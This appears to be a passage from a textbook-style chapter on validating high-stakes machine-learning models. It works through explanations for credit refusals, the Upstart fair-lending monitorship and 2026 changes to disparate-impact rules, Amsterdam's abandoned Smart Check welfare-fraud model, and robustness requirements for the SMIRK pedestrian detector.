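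An older kind of model, the scorecard, shows how a lender can derive the reasons for a refusal. A scorecard adds up an applicant's points for each factor and refuses anyone whose total is below a cutoff, such as 600. The lender can then give as reasons the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average. The commentary accepts, among other methods, using the average for applicants who only just passed or the average for all applicants.

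| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 170 | 175 | 5 | 190 | 20 |
| Share of card limits in use | 85 | 130 | 45 | 135 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 70 | 105 | 35 | 100 | 30 |
| Recent applications for credit | 95 | 110 | 15 | 130 | 35 |
| Income compared with debts | 140 | 85 | −55 | 100 | −40 |
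| Total | 560 | 605 | 45 | 655 | 95 |

The applicant has 560 points, so the bank refuses the loan. Whether the bank compares the applicant with those who just passed or with all applicants, the main reason is that the applicant is using too much of the available credit on their cards. The second reason is a short credit history in the first comparison and too many recent applications in the second. This difference could matter to the applicant, who can stop applying for loans but can only wait for their credit history to lengthen. The bank should choose the comparison before the model is approved and keep to it.

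Reasons for refusal are harder to identify with a machine-learning model, because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose the personal-loan model gives an applicant a 16% risk of default, above the bank's limit of 10%. If the validator replaces the applicant's card use with a typical value, the predicted risk falls to 9%. Replacing only the length of credit history lowers it to 8%, and replacing both lowers it to 6%. The separate reductions of 7 and 8 percentage points add up to 15, but replacing both factors lowers the risk by only 10, so the validator can't just assign each factor its own reduction.

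One common solution, the *Shapley value*, averages a factor's effect over every order in which the replacements could happen. With two factors there are two orders:

$$\text{card use: } \frac{(16-9)+(8-6)}{2}=4.5 \qquad \text{credit history: } \frac{(16-8)+(9-6)}{2}=5.5$$

The two values add up to the full 10 points, and the length of credit history ranks first. With 200 inputs there are too many orders to try them all, so software estimates the averages or uses shortcuts that suit the type of model.

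The calculation can still produce a misleading letter. If the model has six different measures of card debt, each may be assigned about a sixth of card debt's effect, and none may reach the top four even if card debt was the main reason for the refusal. Adding up the shares of related inputs before ranking them avoids this. A validator can also test the letters by setting the factors named in them to typical values for a sample of refused applicants and running the model again. If the model still refuses most of them, the letters may name the wrong factors. In the scorecard example, correcting only card use raises the total to 605, a pass, while correcting only the length of credit history raises it to 595.

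Some lenders' models affect refusals only indirectly. Upstart, an online platform that assesses borrowers for banks and investors, uses a model that predicts the risks of default and of early repayment, which costs lenders interest. According to Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, a pricing program turns these risks into an interest rate, and Upstart declines an applicant when the rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. Upstart (2020) lists an "adverse action notice", the official name for a refusal letter, among the documents its applicants may receive. A letter that gave only a high interest rate as the reason would have much the same defect as one that gave only a low score. To give useful reasons, Upstart has to identify the facts that raised the predicted risk.

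### A search for a less discriminatory model

Upstart also let Relman Colfax examine its model for racial and other disparities and publish the results. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders' use of education data could put graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges at a disadvantage. Upstart disputed the findings. In December 2020 it agreed with that group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund that Relman Colfax would act as an independent monitor. Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and instead grouped them by graduates' incomes, with an adjustment for colleges that mainly serve one minority group.

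The monitor first needed to know which group each applicant belonged to. Outside mortgage lending, lenders usually have no information about applicants' race, so the monitor used estimates based on surnames and addresses. An applicant with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group. The estimates were too unreliable to use for American Indian and multiracial applicants.

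The legal test for *disparate impact*, which is discrimination by effect regardless of intent, had three steps. The first was to check whether the model disadvantaged a protected group. If it did, the second was to check whether the model served a legitimate business need. The third was to look for a less discriminatory alternative that would still meet that need.

For the first step, the monitor looked for statistically significant selection ratios below 0.90. It chose 0.90 instead of the 0.80 in the hiring guidelines because a developer can change an automated credit model and measure the results fairly easily, whereas the effects of changing a hiring test are harder to predict. The stricter threshold also leads to more searches for alternatives. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and early 2022. The published reports omit the exact figures to protect Upstart's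 confidential information.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of four reports, describes how the monitor searched for an alternative model. The monitor used optimization software to try many combinations of the existing input variables, and it also adjusted the settings that control training. It calculated the error and the disparities for each retrained model. Under its rules, it would not recommend an alternative that created significant new disparities for another group or became meaningfully less accurate for one group than for another.

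Most candidates either added too much error or didn't improve the ratios. The report focuses on two, Model 2 and Model 4. It gives error in points on Upstart's own scale, where lower is better.

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
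| Prediction of default alone | About the same | Finds fewer of the defaulters, but wrongly flags fewer people who repay |

Both models improved the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants. Model 4 raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90. The monitor's limit for additional error was 10 points, so it would probably have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4. Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor never checked whether Model 2 would have become less accurate for some groups than for others. It recommended instead that Upstart apply the same method to later versions.

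The table also shows that the costs and benefits would go to different companies. Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so it would gain directly from either alternative. The banks and investors would bear the expected loss, although Upstart could suffer later if they took their money elsewhere.

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false. In a check on loans from 2017 and early 2018, the existing model and both alternatives predicted too many defaults. The monitor also had no way to find out how rejected applicants would have repaid. If the existing model wrongly rejected reliable borrowers, the data don't show how they would have repaid, so the benefit of an alternative that would have accepted them isn't measured.

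### How much accuracy to give up

The monitor and Upstart never agreed on how accurate an alternative had to be, and their disagreement was partly about statistics. Upstart tests its models by *cross-validation*, which means dividing the data into parts, training the model on all but one, measuring the error on the part left out, and repeating this until each part has been left out once. The error varies from part to part, and the two sides used this variation differently.

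The real scores are confidential, so the scores below are invented. They have the published uncertainty of 10 points and the same average gap as Model 2.

| Part of the data left out | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 470 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 530 | 500 |
| Alternative's error | 474 | 496 | 504 | 516 | 534 | 504.8 |
| Difference | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.8 |

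The monitor looked at how much the existing model's error varied. In this example, the error has a standard deviation of 22.4, so the standard error of the average is $22.4/\sqrt{5}$, or 10. The average would fall within 10 points of 500 about 68% of the time, and since 504.8 is inside that range, the alternative is acceptable. The monitor argued that Upstart had already accepted this much uncertainty when it chose the existing model, so Upstart would have difficulty claiming that an alternative in the same range couldn't serve its business.

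Upstart compared the models directly on each part. The differences hardly vary from part to part, and their average has a standard error of about 0.5. The gap of 4.8 is almost ten times that error, so the alternative is clearly less accurate.

Upstart's method is the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate than another, because some parts of the data are difficult for both models and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty. But a difference can be real and still too small to matter. To support this point, the monitor trained two models on loans from before December 2018. The less discriminatory one had 8.9 points more error on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 more on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five parts of the later data. This evidence is only suggestive, because the monitor had used data from up to 2021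 to decide which variables to remove, and it tested a simpler model than the one Upstart used.

The monitor's range also has a weakness, because it depends on the amount of testing. With 15 test results instead of five, the monitor calculated a range closer to 5 points, and Model 2 still fits, but only just. With enough further testing, Model 2 would presumably fail without any change in the model or Upstart's business. More testing also makes Upstart's standard harder to meet, because even a tiny loss of accuracy eventually becomes statistically significant.

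In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, warns that lenders will rarely if ever adopt a less discriminatory model if they insist that it be as accurate as the existing one. Developers optimize the existing model for one metric, so alternatives usually do worse on it. Elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Upstart replies that, unlike an ordinary bank, its business depends on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible, and that these investors are very sensitive to errors. It also says its own approach can substantially reduce disparities, a claim the monitor didn't verify. In a joint announcement, Upstart (2024) maintains that its measures achieve the same fairness objectives as those the monitor recommended.

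The monitor acknowledges that a court might side with Upstart. Neither standard seems ideal for an approver, who would do better to decide beforehand how large a loss of accuracy matters to the business. Some lenders already do this, for example by setting the limit at a 5% drop in a standard accuracy measure. Upstart usually wants an improvement of at least 1 point before it updates a model, because updates cost money. This suggests that it can accept small differences, though it doesn't show that it could accept a difference of 10 points.

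Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. But for cost reasons, it planned to use its newest search method to reduce disparities only when the ratio was below 0.80, unless the model was also overestimating a group's risk of default. The monitor wanted Upstart to use that method whenever the ratio was below 0.90. The monitor had the expertise, independence and data to challenge the model but couldn't make Upstart change it, so that part of its challenge wasn't effective by the bank regulators' definition.

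### The disparate-impact rule in 2025 and 2026

Since that review, the federal government has withdrawn much of the legal basis for the three-step test. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, proposed new rules on November 13, 2025. Orrick's *CFPB’s 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight* (2026) describes a December 2025 CFPB report that set out a significant shift in the agency's oversight. The CFPB issued the final rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

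Financial Services Perspectives (2026) identifies three main changes. The CFPB no longer interprets ECOA as supporting claims of disparate impact, the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit becomes narrower, and for-profit lenders face new restrictions on *special purpose credit programs*, which offer credit to disadvantaged groups. The CFPB bases the first change on ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race, concluding that this phrase doesn't refer to an action's effects (KPMG, 2026). The duty to give reasons for refusal isn't among the changes.

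If the CFPB is right, ECOA no longer requires a lender to calculate the selection ratio or search for a less discriminatory model. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and the monitor takes this to include using a *close proxy*, a variable that predicts default solely or largely because it is correlated with a protected characteristic. In Upstart's case, the monitor found no evidence of close proxies for race, but it did find a selection ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants. Under the new rule, its review for ECOA purposes could have stopped at the proxy test, without a search for Model 2.

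In the proxy test, the monitor examined the input variables one at a time. A machine-learning model can combine several harmless-looking variables into something that closely tracks race, and the monitor says its method couldn't detect this. When the disparate-impact test was also in force, the selection ratio could at least show that outcomes differed.

The agencies have also withdrawn some of the texts behind the monitor's standard. The monitor relied on official commentary to Regulation B, under which a practice could be illegal if a lender could meet its business need "as well" by less discriminatory means. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that the rule eliminates all references to this kind of discrimination. The monitor had also cited a 1997 OCC bulletin on credit scoring, whose appendix discussed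 replacing a variable with a similarly predictive but less discriminatory one. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded that bulletin the same day the OCC issued the new model guidance. During the dispute, Upstart had offered the advocacy groups a special purpose credit program, and the new restrictions could make such a program harder to offer.

The courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a lawsuit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on October 29, 2026. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs want to stop all three changes and argue that discrimination in lending persists, sometimes in new forms that involve AI. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase'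 Fair Lending Rules* calls it the second suit against the rule. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015.

A bank that approves a personal-loan model in December 2026 therefore has to decide for itself whether to keep the selection-ratio test. Dropping it saves some work and avoids arguments about accuracy. But if a court later overturns the rule, the bank may have to defend thousands of refusals made by a model whose effects on different groups it never measured.

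## A welfare-fraud model that passed its tests and failed its pilot

Amsterdam measured how its model affected different groups, both before and during use. In 2019 the city's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model that selects welfare applications for investigation. In the first test, the model wrongly flagged too many migrants. The developers corrected this, and the model did well in a second test. But when the city tried the model on live applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and the city abandoned it.

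Most of the figures come from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and several versions of the model through a public records request. European data protection law kept the city from handing over applicants' records, so Lighthouse designed tests, and city officials ran them and returned aggregate results. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but the city couldn't reproduce its split between training and test data, and some results for the corrected model differ from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding can explain.

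### What the city wanted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application for benefits and sends the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Applicants may be waiting for money during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), an article by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

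Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, lists four goals for the pilot: detect unlawful applications more effectively, reduce the proportion of false positives, reduce bias, and make decisions easier to explain. None of these goals has a numerical target, though the city expected the model to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million annually.

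A flagged application would go to employees for review rather than be refused automatically. According to *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government website that describes public bodies' algorithms, one employee would check whether the application needed investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

The city had reason to be careful because an algorithm in the country's child care benefits system had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

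### Fifteen factors, and no nationality among them

The developers chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced it, gives the general formula. For a yes-or-no question such as Smart Check's, it usually takes this form:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15}),$$

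where $p$ is the risk score, $\beta_0$ a starting value, $x_1$ to $x_{15}$ the applicant's data, and each $f$ a curve that gives the contribution of one factor.

*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes how the software learns these curves. The software grows a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, using only the first factor. It does the same for each of the other factors in turn, then starts another round with the first. Each tree corrects a little of the remaining error, and the software merges all the trees for a factor into one curve.

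Smart Check flagged applicants with a score above 0.56. Its factors included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Here is how an invented applicant's score might come about:

| | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.10 |
| Earlier welfare benefits | +0.35 |
| Assets | −0.20 |
| Addresses on file | +0.30 |
| The other twelve factors | −0.05 |
| Total | +0.30 |

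A total of 0.30 corresponds to a score of 0.57, so the model flags the application. Without the addresses' contribution, the total would be 0 and the score 0.50, and the model would not flag it. In this kind of model, a factor contributes the same amount whatever the other factors are, so there is no need to average over the orders in which factors are added, as there was for the credit model's Shapley values. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) therefore calls such explanations of single predictions exact.

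An investigator can see from this table that the addresses pushed the score over the threshold. But the table doesn't show whether having many addresses indicates an incorrect application or mostly a recent move to the city. Suppose 30% of honest migrants and 15% of other honest applicants have enough addresses to push their scores above 0.56. The model will then wrongly flag honest migrants twice as often as the others, even though it has no data on nationality.

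The city left gender, nationality and age out of the model and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) gives the example of a school whose admission model rejects nearly all foreign applicants. Removing nationality from the model doesn't change the results, because postal codes are closely related to nationality. Removing every factor related to nationality would probably leave little to predict with. The city still needed applicants' nationalities for its bias tests.

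### Four measures of the same gap

Lighthouse calculated four fairness metrics for the first version of the model. A flag is wrong if the application did not warrant investigation.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (*false-positive share*) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation (false-positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
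| Wrong flags, out of all flags (*false discovery rate*) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three metrics, but Dutch applicants fare worse on the fourth because a larger share of the flags they receive are wrong.

The city chose the false-positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It argued that the false discovery rate is focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions. The choice fits the handbook's recommendation to look at false positives when a model's interventions can hurt people. The false-positive share is also more practical than the false-positive rate, because the city can calculate it by investigating only the people the model flags. To calculate the rate, the city would also need to know how many of the others had a correct application.

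But the false-positive share has a weakness, which shows in its relation to the false-positive rate. If $\pi$ is the proportion of a group that warrants investigation, then

$$\text{false-positive share} = \text{false-positive rate} \times (1-\pi).$$

The figures in the table imply that $\pi$ was about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false-positive share to 13.7%, equal to the Dutch share, the non-Dutch false-positive rate would have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. The model would have met the city's definition of fairness, but honest non-Dutch applicants would still have been more likely to be wrongly flagged than honest Dutch applicants.

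Closing the gap in false-positive shares also widens the gap in false discovery rates. If the non-Dutch false-positive share fell to 13.7% and the number of correct flags stayed the same, the non-Dutch false discovery rate would fall from 33% to 28%, further below the Dutch 40%. Lighthouse found that the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially after the city's correction.

If $\pi$ differs between two groups and the model makes any wrong flags, the groups can't have the same flag rate, false-positive rate and false discovery rate all at once. But a more accurate model can narrow all three gaps, so Lighthouse goes too far when it calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed and says that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. A perfect model would have flagged 47% and 60% of the two groups, shrinking the gap in flag rates from 18 points to 13,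 with no wrong flags in either group. An approver has to choose between metrics only once the developers can't make the model more accurate.

### From the first objections to the second test

The Participation Council was the first outside body to reject Smart Check, before there were any test results. This committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives advised the city on welfare. City staff presented the model to the council in the fall of 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It objected to variables such as year of birth, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped age and several other variables but continued with the project. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting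 firm Deloitte all approved it.

The developers had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. For the first bias test, in May 2022, they ran it on applications from April 26, 2021 to March 28, 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Measured by false-positive share, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, men 14% more often than women, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

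The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions in the same way, which few organizations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. Without this comparison, the city could have concluded that the model had copied its bias from the caseworkers.

The team knew that the project would end if it couldn't correct the bias, so it tried *reweighting*, which makes some training examples count more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula. An example from group $s$ with label $c$ gets the weight

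$$w = \frac{P(s)\,P(c)}{P(s \text{ and } c)},$$

which is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. Suppose there are 1,000 past investigations, 800 of people with a Western nationality and 200 of people with a non-Western one:

| | Number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, warranted investigation | 400 | 424 | 1.06 |
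| Western, did not | 400 | 376 | 0.94 |
| Non-Western, warranted investigation | 130 | 106 | 0.82 |
| Non-Western, did not | 70 | 94 | 1.34 |

Before reweighting, 50% of the Western cases and 65% of the non-Western cases warranted investigation. After reweighting, both figures were 53%, which makes the model less likely to associate signs of a non-Western nationality with risk. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions as these. The team corrected only for Western and non-Western nationality, not for sex or any other characteristic.

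Reweighting can make a model appear fairer by causing it to miss more cases in one group. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets with accurate labels for a disease that was more common in one group. When that group was also a minority, the share of its cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points after reweighting. This accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. A missed case leaves a patient untreated, but it spares a welfare applicant an investigation, which benefits the applicant unless the city later finds the error and demands the money back. Missing more cases also makes the model worse at detection, which was another of the city's goals. However, if caseworkers had wrongly labeled some non-Western applicants as suspicious, reweighting could have corrected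 part of that error.

In the second test, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between men and women remained. Lighthouse later found that the gap in false-positive rates between full-time parents and others, which the city had not checked, had grown. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

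Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city on its AI systems for nearly two years, was not reassured. He pointed out that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. If the city corrected that, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in certain postal codes. Each subdivision leaves fewer people in the group, which makes bias harder to detect. The city went ahead anyway. It did not tell the elected city council about the project until March 2023, the month it planned to start the pilot.

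### The pilot

The pilot took place between April and August 2023 according to openresearch.amsterdam, while Lighthouse dates it from June to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The direction of the bias had changed:

| More often wrongly flagged | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, second test | Reweighted model, pilot |
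|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

Accounts of the model's performance conflict. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but was inconclusive about bias. Lighthouse reports that the model mostly led to more investigations and was barely more likely than the old process to find applications that warranted investigation. If Lighthouse is right, false positives must have increased. For example, if 45% of investigations find a problem, 100 investigations include 55 unnecessary ones and 130 include about 72.

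Lighthouse's account seems more reliable here because it rests on group-by-group results that Lighthouse published, whereas openresearch.amsterdam gives only a brief summary. But neither comparison with caseworkers is very strong. According to Lighthouse, the model had fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so there were no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare it with. (The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, at least at the start.)

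In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city executive responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project managers had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city council agreed with the decision in April 2024.

### Why the bias changed direction

The training data helps explain the rise in investigations. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, because they came from people whom caseworkers already suspected, while the old process flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. A model trained on such cases tends to score ordinary applicants too high. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have solved this by raising the threshold above 0.56, but finds the change in bias harder to explain.

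*Chance* is a serious possibility. Lighthouse's methodology gives percentages but not the number of people in each group, so any calculation is rough. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, a gap of about 22%. The 95% confidence interval for the share of women wrongly flagged divided by the share of men, calculated the same way as for the lender's selection ratio, runs from 0.93 to 1.62. It includes 1, so the model may not have been biased against women. If the model made twice as many wrong flags in both groups, the interval would run from 1.02 to 1.47, which just excludes 1. The non-Dutch group was probably smaller than either of these groups, which would make its figures less certain. Lighthouse also compared eight groupings of applicants, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that at least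 one shows a gap by chance.

The project managers' request for another year was therefore statistically reasonable. In the first version of the example, about 3,000 applications would be enough to exclude 1 if the gap stayed the same. At the pilot's pace, a year would have brought in between 3,800 and 6,400. But if the model kept wrongly flagging about 11% of applicants, it would have wrongly flagged at least 400 more people during that year.

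A *changed population* could also have contributed, since the pilot began more than a year after the last applications used in the first test. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyzes one type of change, in which the proportion of true cases in each group changes but true cases still look like earlier true cases, and other cases still look like earlier other cases. Asiaee and Aryan prove that each group's false-positive rate then stays the same, while the share that the model flags can change. The false-positive share also changes, because it depends on $\pi$.

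This kind of drift doesn't explain the reversal, however. The model with a false-positive share of 13.7% for both groups has false-positive rates of 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones. If only 5% of live applicants in each group warranted investigation, the false-positive shares would rise to 25% and 32%, respectively. The bias against non-Dutch applicants would return, which is the opposite of what happened in the pilot.

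So if the reversal was real, the false-positive rates themselves probably changed. A likely reason is that the honest people in the training data were people whom a caseworker had found suspicious and an investigator had then cleared. Most honest applicants have never aroused suspicion, and the model may make quite different mistakes with them.

The *labels* are the third candidate. The city admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that a model trained on past investigations could learn caseworkers' mistakes about an ethnic group. The choice of whom to investigate could also bias the labels. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, they would have cleared a larger share of them. Dutch applicants would then look more honest than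 others in the records, and a model trained on those records would flag non-Dutch applicants too often. This would explain why the first model's bias was the reverse of the caseworkers', although nobody has shown that it happened.

Biased labels explain the second reversal less easily. Reweighting may have overcorrected. If the team judged the new weights on the same applications that had revealed the problem, it could have fitted the correction to quirks of those applications. But the team reweighted only by nationality, and the gap between men and women also reversed. Reweighting could have affected that gap indirectly, as it did the gap for parents. Investigators may also have judged cases differently in the pilot, when their decisions had consequences. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, as caseworkers had. This could mean investigators cleared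 those groups more readily, but they had also judged the flags in the first test, which showed the opposite pattern.

The evidence doesn't identify a single cause, but it shows that the second test was a poor basis for expecting equal treatment in the pilot. The city seems right to have called the bias analysis inconclusive. The handbook includes a question about whether developers trust their labels, and suggests a different approach to fairness if they don't. Because this model was trained on disputed judgments, that question deserved more weight than the choice of metric.

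### Whether the checks worked

According to openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No pilot could have provided that certainty. A larger one would have narrowed the confidence intervals, but some doubt would always have remained, as would some smaller group left to check.

The regional audit office had raised this problem a month earlier. It said the city executive should discuss with the council how certain the city needed to be about bias, and that the executive should decide for itself whether algorithms were fair. In *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), the executive accepted both recommendations and promised that high-risk algorithms would come to it for approval. The letter doesn't mention Smart Check, but both changes would have helped. The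 council could have discussed how much doubt was acceptable before the pilot, rather than after a result that was politically hard to defend.

The outcome was arguably a success for testing. The city looked for bias, limited the model to a pilot, measured the results by group, and stopped before the model affected many people. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had liked its scientific approach, which allowed for the possibility that the model wouldn't work. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, thinks finding a solution will take trial and error, and asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Loek Berkers, one of the model's developers, points out that stopping also meant returning to caseworkers, who had biases of their own. The city promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several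 times.

The critics think the city should have stopped before the pilot. De Zwart accepts that the city used every recommended tool, including a bias test and a human rights assessment, but says it continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea." In his view, the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He would have preferred an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised by the result, and says the council had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory too. *The Limits of Ethical AI* (Lighthouse Reports) presents the dispute as partly about whether some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, however carefully a city builds them.

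The pilot can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides hold the model to different requirements. A fair and accurate model would have satisfied de Koning, but the Participation Council would still have objected to processing every applicant's data to find the 3% whose applications were fraudulent. The city could have ruled on this proportionality objection in March 2022, before it ran any bias tests. It might reasonably have rejected the objection, since caseworkers were already screening every application and more than half of the resulting investigations were unnecessary. But it left the elected council out of that decision, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, complained that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

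The strongest argument for testing is that only the pilot showed how the model treated live applicants. The data protection officer, the commission and Deloitte had all approved the project by then, and the second bias test had supported it. The pilot was useful because the city had collected results by group and someone with the power to stop the model looked at them. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, now says the city won't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

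## Driving software: robustness requirements and the release of a new version

Amsterdam learned from a pilot what its tests had missed, but the pilot led to some unnecessary investigations. A car can kill a pedestrian the first time it fails to recognize one, so its developers have to do far more of the checking before the software is used on public roads. Much of that checking concerns robustness, because cars keep encountering situations unlike those in the training data.

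A Swedish project and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, have described such checks in unusual detail. The Swedish project published its requirements and test results for a pedestrian detector that works only in a simulator. Waymo published the criteria for approving a new version of its software, but not the thresholds.

### From a hazard to a number

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians on country roads, and warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Its *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions in which it should work, is deliberately narrow: a rural road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line.

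If a radar reports an object ahead and the car would hit it within four seconds, the software passes the camera image to a detector, a neural network that draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. A second network then checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data, and a few simple rules exclude impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the image passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

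At a workshop, the project's members identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, although the driver could still brake. It could also brake for something harmless. This *ghost braking* can be fatal too, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. To address both hazards, the whole system is required to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

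The researchers then turned this into numerical requirements for the detector. Within 80 meters, it must find pedestrians with an accuracy of 93% and raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of images. Within 50 meters, it may miss at most 7% of them. It must place pedestrians within 50 centimeters of their true position and process ten images a second. The distances suit this car, which covers 78 meters in four seconds at top speed.

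Another requirement limits repeated mistakes. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector must miss the pedestrian at most once. A single miss hardly matters if the detector gets the next image right a tenth of a second later, but five images take half a second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 meters.

The 93% threshold comes from an example in published guidance, and most of the others come from earlier research on pedestrian detection. Nobody calculated any of them from an acceptable number of deaths. Borg and colleagues checked the 93% in a feasibility study and in simulated drives. That is a reasonable way to choose a target for a demonstrator, but it would be a poor reason to accept the same figure on a real road.

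### Testing with unfamiliar people

The simulator has eight human figures. The researchers ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and divided the resulting images by figure. The detector learned from three figures: two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The developers used two others for their own tests. The final test used a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker, none of whom the detector had seen. (This is the same precaution as splitting skin photographs by patient.) Engineers who had taken no part in building the model ran the final test, with these results:

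| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
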